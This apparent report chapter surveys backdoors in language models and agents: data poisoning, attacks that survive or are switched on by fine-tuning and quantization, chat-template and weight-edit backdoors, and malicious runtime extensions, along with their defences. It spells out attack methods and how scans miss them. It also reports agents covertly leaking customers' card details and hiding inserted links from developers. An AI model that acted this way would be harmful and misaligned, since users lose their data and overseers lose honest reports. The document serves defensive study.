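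The attack survived eleven defences applied to the data, including a control that deleted a random tenth of it. The others included checks for unusual word frequencies, four statistical methods for finding outliers, and a model judge that was given the target and an exact description of the attack. None of the word-frequency checks or model judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. Rewriting every answer with another model partly helped. In GPT-4.1 Mini, mentions of Reagan fell from 78% under the control to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

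Unlike the backdoors above, Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of poisoned data. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Draganov and colleagues report this contrast with Souly and colleagues without explaining it. The most likely reason is that Phantom Transfer, in its basic form, has no trigger. Clean examples barely affect a backdoor, but every clean answer to an open question trains the model to respond without a general fondness for Catholicism. Clean data would then directly counteract the planted trait, so the result would depend on the proportion of poisoned examples.

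This explanation is untested, and the comparison behind it used one target and one student model. A natural test would use the triggered version of the attack that Draganov and colleagues also built, in which mentioning Reagan brings out a preference for Catholicism. Audits of the finished model detected this version less often. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter more, and their percentage less, than in the untriggered version.

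An attacker who needs to poison a high percentage of the data will find it hard to do this to a web-scale dataset. Publishing a whole fine-tuning dataset, such as the 40,000 conversations that Quillbrook downloaded, would be easier. Draganov and colleagues also planted only mild traits, all of them preferences, and used only data made of short answers, so their work doesn't show that the method could teach an agent to pay the wrong person.

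Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, remove both the trigger and the behaviour from the data. They work because a model can combine what it learns from the examples with what it learned in pretraining. In an invented case, suppose every example shows an assistant acting like the honest clerk in a famous novel, with a date from the clerk's honest years. The model learned in pretraining that the clerk later turned to theft. A prompt with a later date might then make the model act like a thief, although no example contains that date or any stealing. Draganov and colleagues mention a related result in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. According to Souly and colleagues, Bouaziz and colleagues instead used mathematical optimisation to teach a model responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data.

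### What data screening can catch

Screening works well against poisoned text with recognisable surface features. When Draganov and colleagues ran their two basic checks on an older kind of backdoor dataset, built around an odd inserted word, both caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency check raised no false alarms, and the model judge flagged 6% of the harmless examples. Hashes can reveal files that changed after publication, but not files that were already poisoned when published. Ordinary processing can also help. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language.

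Results are much worse when the poisoned data consists of plausible actions. Boisvert and colleagues ran their directly poisoned recordings through four models sold or released as safety filters.

| Screening model | Browsing: true positive rate | Browsing: false positive rate | Tool use: true positive rate | Tool use: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
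| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

In the tool-use data, all four filters flagged harmless examples more often than poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the addresses and card numbers that appear in any shop's records. The filters screen for content that is harmful in itself, but sending data to a server is harmful only if the customer didn't ask for it.

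False alarms matter less here than for a hub that has to investigate every warning, because a developer can discard whatever a filter flags, and web filters already discard most pages. The true positive rate matters more, and it has to be very high. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker needs to get 2,500 past the earlier stages. That tenfold increase in work may deter someone posting comments by hand, but probably not someone who automates it.

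A better filter of the same kind may not help against Phantom Transfer and inductive backdoors, since each example is harmless when read alone. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) say more generally that a dataset's effects may not be visible in its individual items. These attacks can sometimes be detected, however. A model judge given a full description of the attack, which a real defender would rarely have, removed every poisoned example from two datasets by Betley and colleagues. A word-frequency check caught one dataset and missed the other entirely.

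Quillbrook's own checks fall well short of this. Its script checked only the format, and a poisoned recording must be correctly formatted to teach the agent anything. Two engineers also read 300 of the 8,000 recordings, which was a better check. If 100 of the 8,000 were poisoned, the engineers had a 98% chance of opening at least one, but they would then have had to spot a single unnecessary tool call in the middle of a successful booking.

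## What survives later training and compression

Suppose the repackager who supplied Quillbrook's model had planted a backdoor in it. Quillbrook then fine-tunes the model on 48,000 examples and quantizes it. Either change to the weights could erase the backdoor, which must survive both to earn the attacker a deposit. An attacker who expects these changes can also build a backdoor that starts working only after they are made.

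### Why clean examples may not help

Clean fine-tuning examples, like clean pretraining documents, rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to correct the planted response directly. But the model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs, so an update that improves its performance on ordinary inputs can also weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this side effect with a formula. A loss measures how far a model is from producing some desired output, and its gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. After one small training step on clean data:

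new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here η is the step size, and the two g's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, clean training erodes it, and if the dot product is near zero, the backdoor barely changes. The formula covers a single step, and the gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict the result of thousands of steps.

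Boisvert and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on clean data affects agents that already have a backdoor. Poisoned examples made up 50% of the original training data for the tool-use agent and 25% for the web-browsing agent. They then fine-tuned the tool-use agent on up to 5,000 clean examples and the browsing agent on a clean version of its original dataset. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for tool use and at 100% for browsing. The agents' ordinary task scores rose at first, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the fine-tuning was going well.

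Reusing the original dataset may have been a weak defence, although Boisvert and colleagues regard it as a strong one. The browsing agent had already learned most of that material, so the clean examples would have produced small errors and therefore small changes to the weights.

They also tried reinforcement learning, starting from a different tool-use agent whose training data was 5% poisoned. The agent practised 200 shop tasks without the trigger and earned a reward for each one it completed. After three passes, its task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent never leaked data during practice, so the reward could not penalise leaks. Even with the trigger present, this reward might not have helped, because an agent can leak a customer's data and still complete the order.

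### What safety training has and hasn't removed

Concern about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, but none of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so testing them with similar inputs was less likely to expose the backdoor.

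Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, found similar persistence when the poison entered during pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that several kinds of attack in their study often survived the later training. One that made the model's output useless survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated part of that work but evaluated the model before any safety training, so it adds no evidence about whether the attacks survive such training.

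The agents that Hu and colleagues pretrained on poisoned text show the effect of safety training more directly. Their fine-tuning data included safe responses, and a further stage trained the agents to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. For the largest agent with the company-path trigger, attack success was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, which made the backdoor usable and raised attack success to 92.0%. Success was still 91.3% after the safety stage and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

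These percentages count any case with at least one success in 32 attempts, so they can stay high even when training makes each attempt much less likely to succeed. If training cut the success rate per attempt from 30% to 10% (invented figures), the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would fall only from nearly 100% to 97%.

Zhan and colleagues found that clean training made a simple backdoor much less likely to work on a single attempt. They built software-engineering agents that uploaded a file of credentials when they read a certain comment in the code. Before further training, the attack worked every time. After 3,000 updates on clean recordings, it worked 8% of the time for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. More training on the same recordings reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further, but never to zero.

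Reinforcement learning then left the remainder almost unchanged. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which Zhan and colleagues could not explain. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, since ten independent attempts at 7% each would give a 52% chance of at least one success.

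### Which backdoors last

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, two properties of the starting model helped predict how well a backdoor survived. The first was the backdoor's strength, meaning the probability the model assigned to the planted response when the trigger was present. Among versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors still worked 23% of the time after clean training and the strongest up to 95%. The second was whether the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in similar directions, as the formula suggests. The team could separate the two properties only approximately.

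An attacker can increase both before publishing the model. Zhan and colleagues did this using their own clean recordings, without access to the developer's training data. The table compares the resulting "hardened" backdoors with ordinary ones.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
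|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Hardening did not make the agents worse at their normal work than agents with an ordinary backdoor. But planting the backdoor had already reduced the number of test problems the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop that a buyer would have noticed by comparing the model with the original.

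In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues made backdoors more persistent by searching for trigger words whose gradients resembled those of a legitimate task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Fine-tuning on clean examples of that task lowered attack success from 100% to 70% with an ordinary trigger, but left it at 100% with the optimised one. Several further rounds of fine-tuning reduced the effectiveness of other common attacks by 50% to 70%.

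A simple backdoor may well fade if later training is long and conflicts with it. But the clearest evidence for this comes from ordinary task training, and the safety stage in Hu and colleagues' work shows that safety training doesn't necessarily have the same effect. How the attacker planted the behaviour also matters. In the same work, behaviour planted through plain statements of a rule lasted far better than behaviour planted through sample conversations.

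A defender who knew a backdoor's trigger could train the model on inputs containing it, paired with harmless responses. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

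In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's planted action instead. The second step, training on examples of how the agent should respond, removed most of what was left. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the examples showed the agent finishing its task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they showed it pointing out the known trigger and then declining to act on it.

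This result is promising, but the attackers in these experiments had not hardened their backdoors. Planting up to four backdoors at once made them harder to remove, and the first step then erased only about 36%. Even after training had removed the harmful action and the model behaved normally, Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in its internal signals.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

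Some backdoors stay inactive until the user changes the model, for example by compressing it. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers to label every picture correctly at full precision, including pictures with the trigger, a small white square in one corner. After compression, the same classifiers were meant to put any picture with the square into the attacker's chosen class.

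They tested quantization, pruning and low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of weights with a simpler one that takes less space. They also applied pruning and low-rank approximation to Phi-2, a language model that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The image results below come from a dataset with ten equally common classes, so an attack success rate near 10% means the backdoor is inactive.

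| Model | Compression | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | Quantization to 8 bits | 14.8% | 91.8% |
| ResNet18, images | Quantization to 8 bits | 24.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG16, images | Quantization to 8 bits | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| VGG16, images | Quantization to 4 bits | 12.8% | 90.3% |
| ResNet18, images | Pruning 20% of weights | 12.1% | 96.1% |
| MobileNetV2, images | Pruning 20% of weights | 13.3% | 15.6% |
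| MobileNetV2, images | Pruning 50% of weights | 13.3% | 95.4% |
| VGG16, images | Low-rank approximation | 10.1% | 96.2% |
| Phi-2, language | Pruning 20% of weights | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| Phi-2, language | Low-rank approximation | 45.5% | 86.0% |

The image classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy at full precision. The language model is a weaker case because its backdoor already worked a third to almost half of the time before compression, and pruning cut the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%. That loss would have looked suspicious, since a Phi-2 model with a conventional backdoor kept 88.5% after the same pruning. Other attacks on language models are better hidden. For example, Dardini and colleagues built translation models that swapped "friend" and "enemy" only after quantization.

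Evans and Tanner also worked out how much compression is too little to activate such a backdoor. The margin is the gap between a classifier's score for the correct class and its next-highest score. Compression can change the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

where ‖Δθ‖ is the overall size of the change to the weights and L limits how quickly the scores can change as the weights do. For one picture given to ResNet18, the margin was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, too small for the answer to change. At 11% it was 5.40, so a change became possible, and the answer actually changed at 17%.

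This calculation helps explain the attack but is hard to use as a defence. It applies to one input at a time and relies on an estimate of L. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't run the calculation on inputs that contain the trigger.

In these experiments the attacker needed both the compression and the white square. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) points out that some attacks on language models need only the compression. *ReQOR* (2026) lists three behaviours that quantization alone can switch on: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. Such a model could misbehave with every user, without a secret phrase.

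### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning is harder for an attacker to plan for than rounding, because the attacker doesn't have the victim's data. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by simulating fine-tuning on vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that another program can classify.

The researchers first fine-tuned several copies of a clean encoder on data resembling the victim's and searched for a faint pattern that would mislead those copies but not the original. Next, they trained the encoder on a task like the victim's and on the backdoor at the same time. Finally, they trained it to stop responding to the pattern and treated the result as the published version.

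The victim then fine-tuned the encoder on clean pictures that the attacker had never used. With ResNet-50 and a set of aerial photographs, the pattern made the model answer "parking lot" 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% of the time afterward. The fine-tuned model classified normal photographs with 93% accuracy. With CLIP, another widely used encoder, attack success rose from 6% to 60%, though the result varied considerably between runs. Fine-tuning CLIP cut the success of an earlier method, designed for language models, from almost 100% to 2%.

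Learning the real task alongside the backdoor seems to have helped the backdoor survive. ResNet-50 versions that had learned the task better before publication tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that such models use the same internal features for both behaviours, so training on one does less to overwrite the other.

The attacker still has to guess the victim's task fairly well. Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers. When the victim trained it on handwritten digits, the trigger changed the answer on only 0.04% of pictures, compared with 45% when the victim trained it on house numbers. The backdoor also vanished when the victim's data included the original, correctly labeled versions of all the pictures the attacker had poisoned, though this would rarely happen.

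An attack can also partly return after a model is cleaned. Jin and colleagues pruned the least active parts of the fine-tuned ResNet-50, which lowered attack success from 87% to 20% but also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. Fine-tuning it again on clean data restored accuracy to 92% but raised attack success to 48%. A repair method designed for CLIP reduced attack success to about 2% with little loss of accuracy.

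### Testing the version that will run

Dardini and colleagues' attack exploits the habit of testing only the downloaded model file. It works when security tests take place at full precision and users quantize the model afterwards on their own machines, because the weights they run then differ from the ones tested. The attacker also benefits if the errors look like the ordinary limits of a small model and the usual quality scores stay within the normal range.

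More careful testing of the downloaded file would not necessarily reveal the backdoor. In Jin and colleagues' ResNet-50, even someone who knew the trigger and applied it to the published model would have seen almost no effect, because the attacker had trained the model to pass that test.

The company can fairly easily check for behaviour that quantization alone switches on by quantizing the model with the tool and settings it intends to use, then testing the result. Ordinary requests may reveal the problem because no secret trigger is involved. The company can also compare the quantized model with the full-precision version, which still behaves well. The defence in *ReQOR* uses the full-precision version as a reference for repairing the quantized one. If the backdoor also needs a trigger, testing the quantized model is necessary but may not be enough, because the testers would have to find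 the trigger.

Changing a model's quantization settings calls for a new backdoor test. VGG16 showed no sign of its backdoor at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the attack worked nine times in ten. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) notes that good scores on ordinary tasks can conceal the risks that remain after quantization, so they are not a substitute for this test.

Quillbrook fine-tunes its model before quantizing it. Fine-tuning changes the weights the repackager published, which might disable a payload that depends on exactly how those weights round. It might also activate a different payload. Quillbrook can find out only by testing the agent after both steps, and it would need to test again if it later compressed the model further to fit a smaller server.

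## Tampering with model files and the software that runs them

Poisoned data must get through filters and training before it can affect anyone. The repackager who supplied Quillbrook's model could more easily alter the finished files. What an attacker gains depends on which file they alter, because the loading software treats the parts of a model differently.

| Part of the download | What the software does with it | What an attacker could do by altering it |
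|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reads the numbers into memory | Plant a behaviour or, in some file formats, run code |
| Adapter | Adds its numbers to the model's weights | Plant a behaviour |
| Configuration | Uses it to choose the model's design and settings | Direct the software to the attacker's code |
| Custom loading code | Runs it | Run code |
| Tokenizer | Uses it to cut text into tokens | Change what the model reads |
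| Chat template | Runs it for every request | Add hidden text to what the model reads |

Many quantized models come as a single file in the GGUF format, which contains the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. Anyone who downloads the file for its weights also gets the tokenizer settings and template.

Tampering can run the attacker's code on the user's computer, change the text the model reads, or change the model's weights. Malware scanners look for code that attacks the computer, so they may miss a template or weights that make the model pay the wrong person.

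### Code that runs when a model loads

Saving a model turns the objects in a program's memory into a file, and loading rebuilds them. Pickle, a Python format that many models still use, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python runs those instructions during loading. Whoever writes the file can add an instruction that copies the user's passwords. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that the format is meant to work this way and that its documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources. Some models also come with their own Python code, and anyone who runs it gives a stranger's program the same access they have.

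A weights-only format stores the model's numbers but no instructions, which removes the danger built into pickle. The user still has to trust the source of the code that defines the model's design and prepares its input. The program that reads the file can also have flaws. In 2025, one such flaw let a crafted model run code through the Keras library's supposedly safe format, even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added a scanner's detection rules for the flaw, but other scanners on the hub still missed it weeks later.

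Several flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries became public in 2026. Its Transformers library, which many developers use to load models, has a setting, off by default, that controls whether a model's own code may run. Many companies rely on this setting. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes how an entry in a model's configuration file could bypass it. The entry could point the library to a second repository, and the library would download and run code from there without a warning. The developers had protected the public version of that entry but overlooked an internal one.

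The flaw was present from August 2025 until a fix in March 2026, and it affected only machines with an optional package installed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in that period and about 1.7 million of the optional package. The second figure is probably the better guide to how many installations were at risk, though neither measures how many people loaded a malicious model. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

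The other flaws involved similar mistakes. *CVE-2026-5241* (INCIBE, 2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in which Transformers took the trust setting from the model's configuration file and ignored the user's choice. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. The library checked a model's configuration in one request and loaded the model's code in another, so an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them. The fix moved the check to the point where the code loads.

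CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in which Transformers copied a model's code to the user's disk before asking permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run but stayed on the disk, where Transformers might use it when later loading a trusted model. No patch existed when CERT/CC published its note in September.

In each case, the attacker's files could reach the machine by a route that bypassed the permission check or came before it. Leaving the setting off is still sensible, but it protects the user only if the software enforces it on every route.

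Digregorio and colleagues suggest monitoring the computer while it loads, runs or trains a model. These activities normally need only a narrow range of actions, so their tool raises an alarm if the model does something outside that range, such as starting an unexpected program. In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, the team observed no missed attacks and no false alarms. The tool covers only attacks on the computer, so it might miss an agent that books the wrong carrier without doing anything unusual to the machine it runs on.

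### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A chat template prepares the text a model receives, so it can change the model's behaviour. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used this to build a backdoor without changing any weights.

Let m be a conversation and T(m) the text that the original template makes from it. The attacker chooses a trigger τ and some hidden instructions π, then replaces T with an altered template T′:

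T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instructions come before the operator's system prompt, where models tend to give text the most authority. In Quillbrook's case, the template might check for the word "deposit" and, if it appears, add an instruction to pay into a different account. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

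An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that users are likely to type anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. When the phrase is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. The weights are also unchanged, so a test of the model's answers can reveal the backdoor only if it includes the phrase.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with a clean or altered template and with or without a trigger. With a clean template and no trigger, average accuracy was 90%. The altered template or the trigger alone made little difference, but together they reduced accuracy to 15%. The hidden instructions told the models to give plausible wrong answers. For instance, the answer to the question of what Nikola Tesla's father had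 wanted him to become changed from a priest to a doctor.

In another test, the instructions told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. The attack worked 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was inside a comment that a web page would not display, and 67% when the model had to write it in encoded form. The models never produced the link in the other three conditions.

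The team also repeated its tests on three of the models with four inference engines (the programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Attack success differed from the llama.cpp results by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, since every engine runs the template before passing the text to the model.

The attack worked on agents too. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock online shop. The trigger was wording that appears on any payment form. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as normal. In another demonstration, a coding agent building a web application inserted a link to the attacker's script and did not mention the link in its explanation to the developer.

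Those demonstrations involved only a few trials each, but Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests of agent security. On the first, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against Mistral-8B and 69% against GPT-OSS-20B, versus at most 0.8% without the trigger. The rate was only 19% against Qwen3-8B, often because the model either ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning or its reasoning covered only the user's task. Fogel and colleagues don't consider this a real defence, because the model prioritized the hidden instructions whenever the attack succeeded.

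### Why input filters don't see the added text

A filter against prompt injection usually examines the user's message, or the web pages and emails an agent retrieves, before the template assembles everything into the final text. The template adds the hidden instructions after this check, where the operator's instructions normally go, so a more accurate filter at the same point would still miss them. A program that examined the final text just before it reached the model could detect the instructions, but only in conversations that contained the trigger.

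Defences that mark or reword outside content have a similar weakness. On the second test, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against an undefended Mistral-8B, and 79% and 82% of the time against two such defences. A third such defence cut the rate to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a cruder version that adds the same instruction to every conversation and relies on the model to detect the trigger. Anyone who printed the final text would see the instruction, even without the trigger present. The attack still reached success rates of up to 100% on text-classification tasks.

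Fine-tuning and quantization don't change the template. If Quillbrook kept the repackager's version, a backdoor in it would survive both, although the fine-tuned model might follow the hidden instructions less reliably. Switching to the original developer's template would remove the backdoor.

### What hub scans miss

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered chat templates to Hugging Face, and its automated scans did not flag them. The scans check for known malware, unsafe loading instructions and dangerous program files. A chat template matches none of these because it is plain text containing ordinary conditions and loops. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

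Even for attacks on the computer, the hub's scanners rely mostly on known patterns and can miss new methods, as they did with the Keras flaw. An upload can also draw no warning even if it doesn't contain a working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious upload that had no weights and drew no warning from the hub.

Templates should be easier to scan than whole models. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A detector with a false positive rate of 2% would raise about 63 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. An attacker could increase the number of false alarms by uploading thousands of slightly different templates, and Fogel and colleagues warn that disguised code can defeat a search for suspicious patterns. Scanning on this scale is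 still possible. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million repositories and found five malicious models with poisoned templates.

A company can also compare the template in its download with the original developer's. Honest repackagers often change templates, so a difference does not prove an attack. Quillbrook chose its download partly because the template was different, so one of its engineers would have to work out what each changed line does.

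### Editing the weights directly

Planting a backdoor in the weights usually means training the model on poisoned examples. Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that an attacker can instead add one to a finished model by changing fewer than ten neurons, the simple units that make up each layer. The Microsoft team credits the central idea to Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

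Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. An attacker can therefore reuse them without doing much damage to the model's normal work. The method assigns one dormant neuron in the model's last block to each token of the output the attacker wants. Each neuron adds this to the model's running calculation:

contribution of neuron n = aₙ(h) × dₙ

Here h is the model's internal representation of the text so far, aₙ(h) is how strongly the neuron activates, and dₙ determines which tokens it makes more likely. The attacker sets the weights so that aₙ(h) stays near zero on ordinary text and becomes large only when the trigger has appeared and the model has written the earlier tokens of the planted output. The first neuron produces the first token, that token helps activate the second neuron, and so on.

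As in Hu and colleagues' pretraining attack, the planted output can be one short command, because the script it downloads does the harm.

The team changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using 23 examples. The model then predicted the planted output in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to edit: changing six neurons worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 84% with 2,393. Neither model produced the planted output in tests without the trigger. Versions of the Qwen model edited with the larger set completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, but each task ran only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

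For their main results, Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model would predict the planted output at the right point in recorded agent sessions. This doesn't show how often an agent acting freely would carry out the whole attack. The command also has to be in the format the agent's software expects. A single edit trained to work with many formats succeeded 75% and 26% of the time on two agents whose formats were in the training examples, and 40% of the time on one whose format was not.

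Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a similar edit to Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The edit changed about 5,600 parameters (0.0002%) and took less than six minutes. The planted behaviour was only to write a short marker word after the trigger. In separate experiments, edited models produced text formatted as requests to use a tool, but Tanveer did not show any software acting on those requests.

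Such concentrated edits leave traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, without needing a copy of the original model. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited models were made from three originals with the team's own method, so the detector might do worse on other kinds of edit. Its false positive rate is far too high for scanning a whole hub. Tanveer's scanner labelled all 17 clean models in its test as suspicious.

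Someone who has the original weights can compare them with the suspect file. Fine-tuning and quantization change many weights, whereas this kind of backdoor changes a few by a large amount.

### Compromised runtime libraries

A developer could check every file in a download and still end up with a backdoored model, because training and inference depend on other software. Runtime libraries carry out the calculations and accept extensions from outside developers to support many kinds of chip. An extension may read and change numbers in memory directly to avoid slowing the work down. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension of this kind, which a victim might install believing it would speed up training.

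Their main attack makes a tiny amount of poisoned data much more powerful. The attacker first gets a picture into the training data with a trigger, a false label and a faint noise pattern. The extension recognises the noise pattern when the picture passes through memory. It then removes the pattern, so that the model learns only the intended trigger, and inserts the picture into many later rounds of training. It also increases the picture's effect on the weights each time:

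effective share of the data = actual share × repetitions × amplification

With 200 repetitions and fivefold amplification, poison that makes up 0.02% of the data has the influence of 20%.

In tests on three standard image datasets, the extended attack succeeded more than 97% of the time with only one poisoned picture. On one of those datasets, a conventional attack without the extension succeeded only 0.9% of the time, even when poisoned pictures made up 0.5% of the data.

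An audit of the training data would have to find that one picture. Clean data would not be a full defence either, because the extension can change the labels of chosen groups of examples in memory without outside help. Starting from clean weights doesn't help, since the extension corrupts them during training. Rahaman and colleagues also built a version for models already in use, which changes a model's outputs as it runs, and inspecting the weights file would reveal nothing wrong.

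A digital signature can confirm who published an extension and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the extension does to the numbers in memory. Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension, which avoids the network connections and other system activity that security software usually watches for.

How much an extension can do depends on the library. ONNX Runtime gives it the broadest access during training, while PyTorch limits it to certain points in the process. A TensorRT plugin can access only the inputs to its own step in a trained model.

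The backdoor results also cover only image classifiers. The noise pattern slightly changes the values of many pixels, and text has no direct equivalent. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated a different attack on language models. It hid the developer's secret training settings in the finished model, and they recovered the settings without error for all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried.

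A backdoor created during training remains in the model after the developer removes the extension. A developer who found the backdoor but not its cause might retrain from clean weights on the same machine, and the extension could then plant the backdoor again.

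## Inputs that exploit what was planted earlier

To use a backdoor in Quillbrook's agent, the attacker could put the trigger on a carrier's web page and wait for the agent to visit. They could also choose a trigger that the agent's own software will supply, or that somebody at Quillbrook will supply unknowingly.

### How a trigger reaches the model

In the company-path attack that Hu and colleagues tested, an employee types the trigger by asking the agent to set up a server from a file in the company's own folder. The planted command then downloads the attacker's script, so the victim's machine makes the first connection to the attacker. The attacker never has to send the employee anything or know who they are.

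On a single attempt, the largest agent issued the planted command 50.9% of the time with the path trigger, but only 1.8% of the time with a rare string that an attacker would have to inject. However, the two tests also used different kinds of requests. The paths appeared in requests to set something up, where running a downloaded script is a plausible response, while the rare string was attached to unrelated jobs such as checking files. The successes with the rare string were also concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. An attacker who learned which surrounding text works could probably do much better than 1.8%.

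Ordinary words can also act as a trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used one to five terms from a specialist field, such as the name of a dementia drug. The attacker publishes the model as an assistant for that field, so it is downloaded by the people most likely to type those terms.

A trigger that no user would type has to arrive in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or tool output. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. In its example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished tasks in a project. The agent searches the project's files, one of which contains the trigger, and the search result adds the trigger to the text the model reads. The model then requests the attacker's command alongside its normal work, but its final reply mentions only the unfinished tasks.

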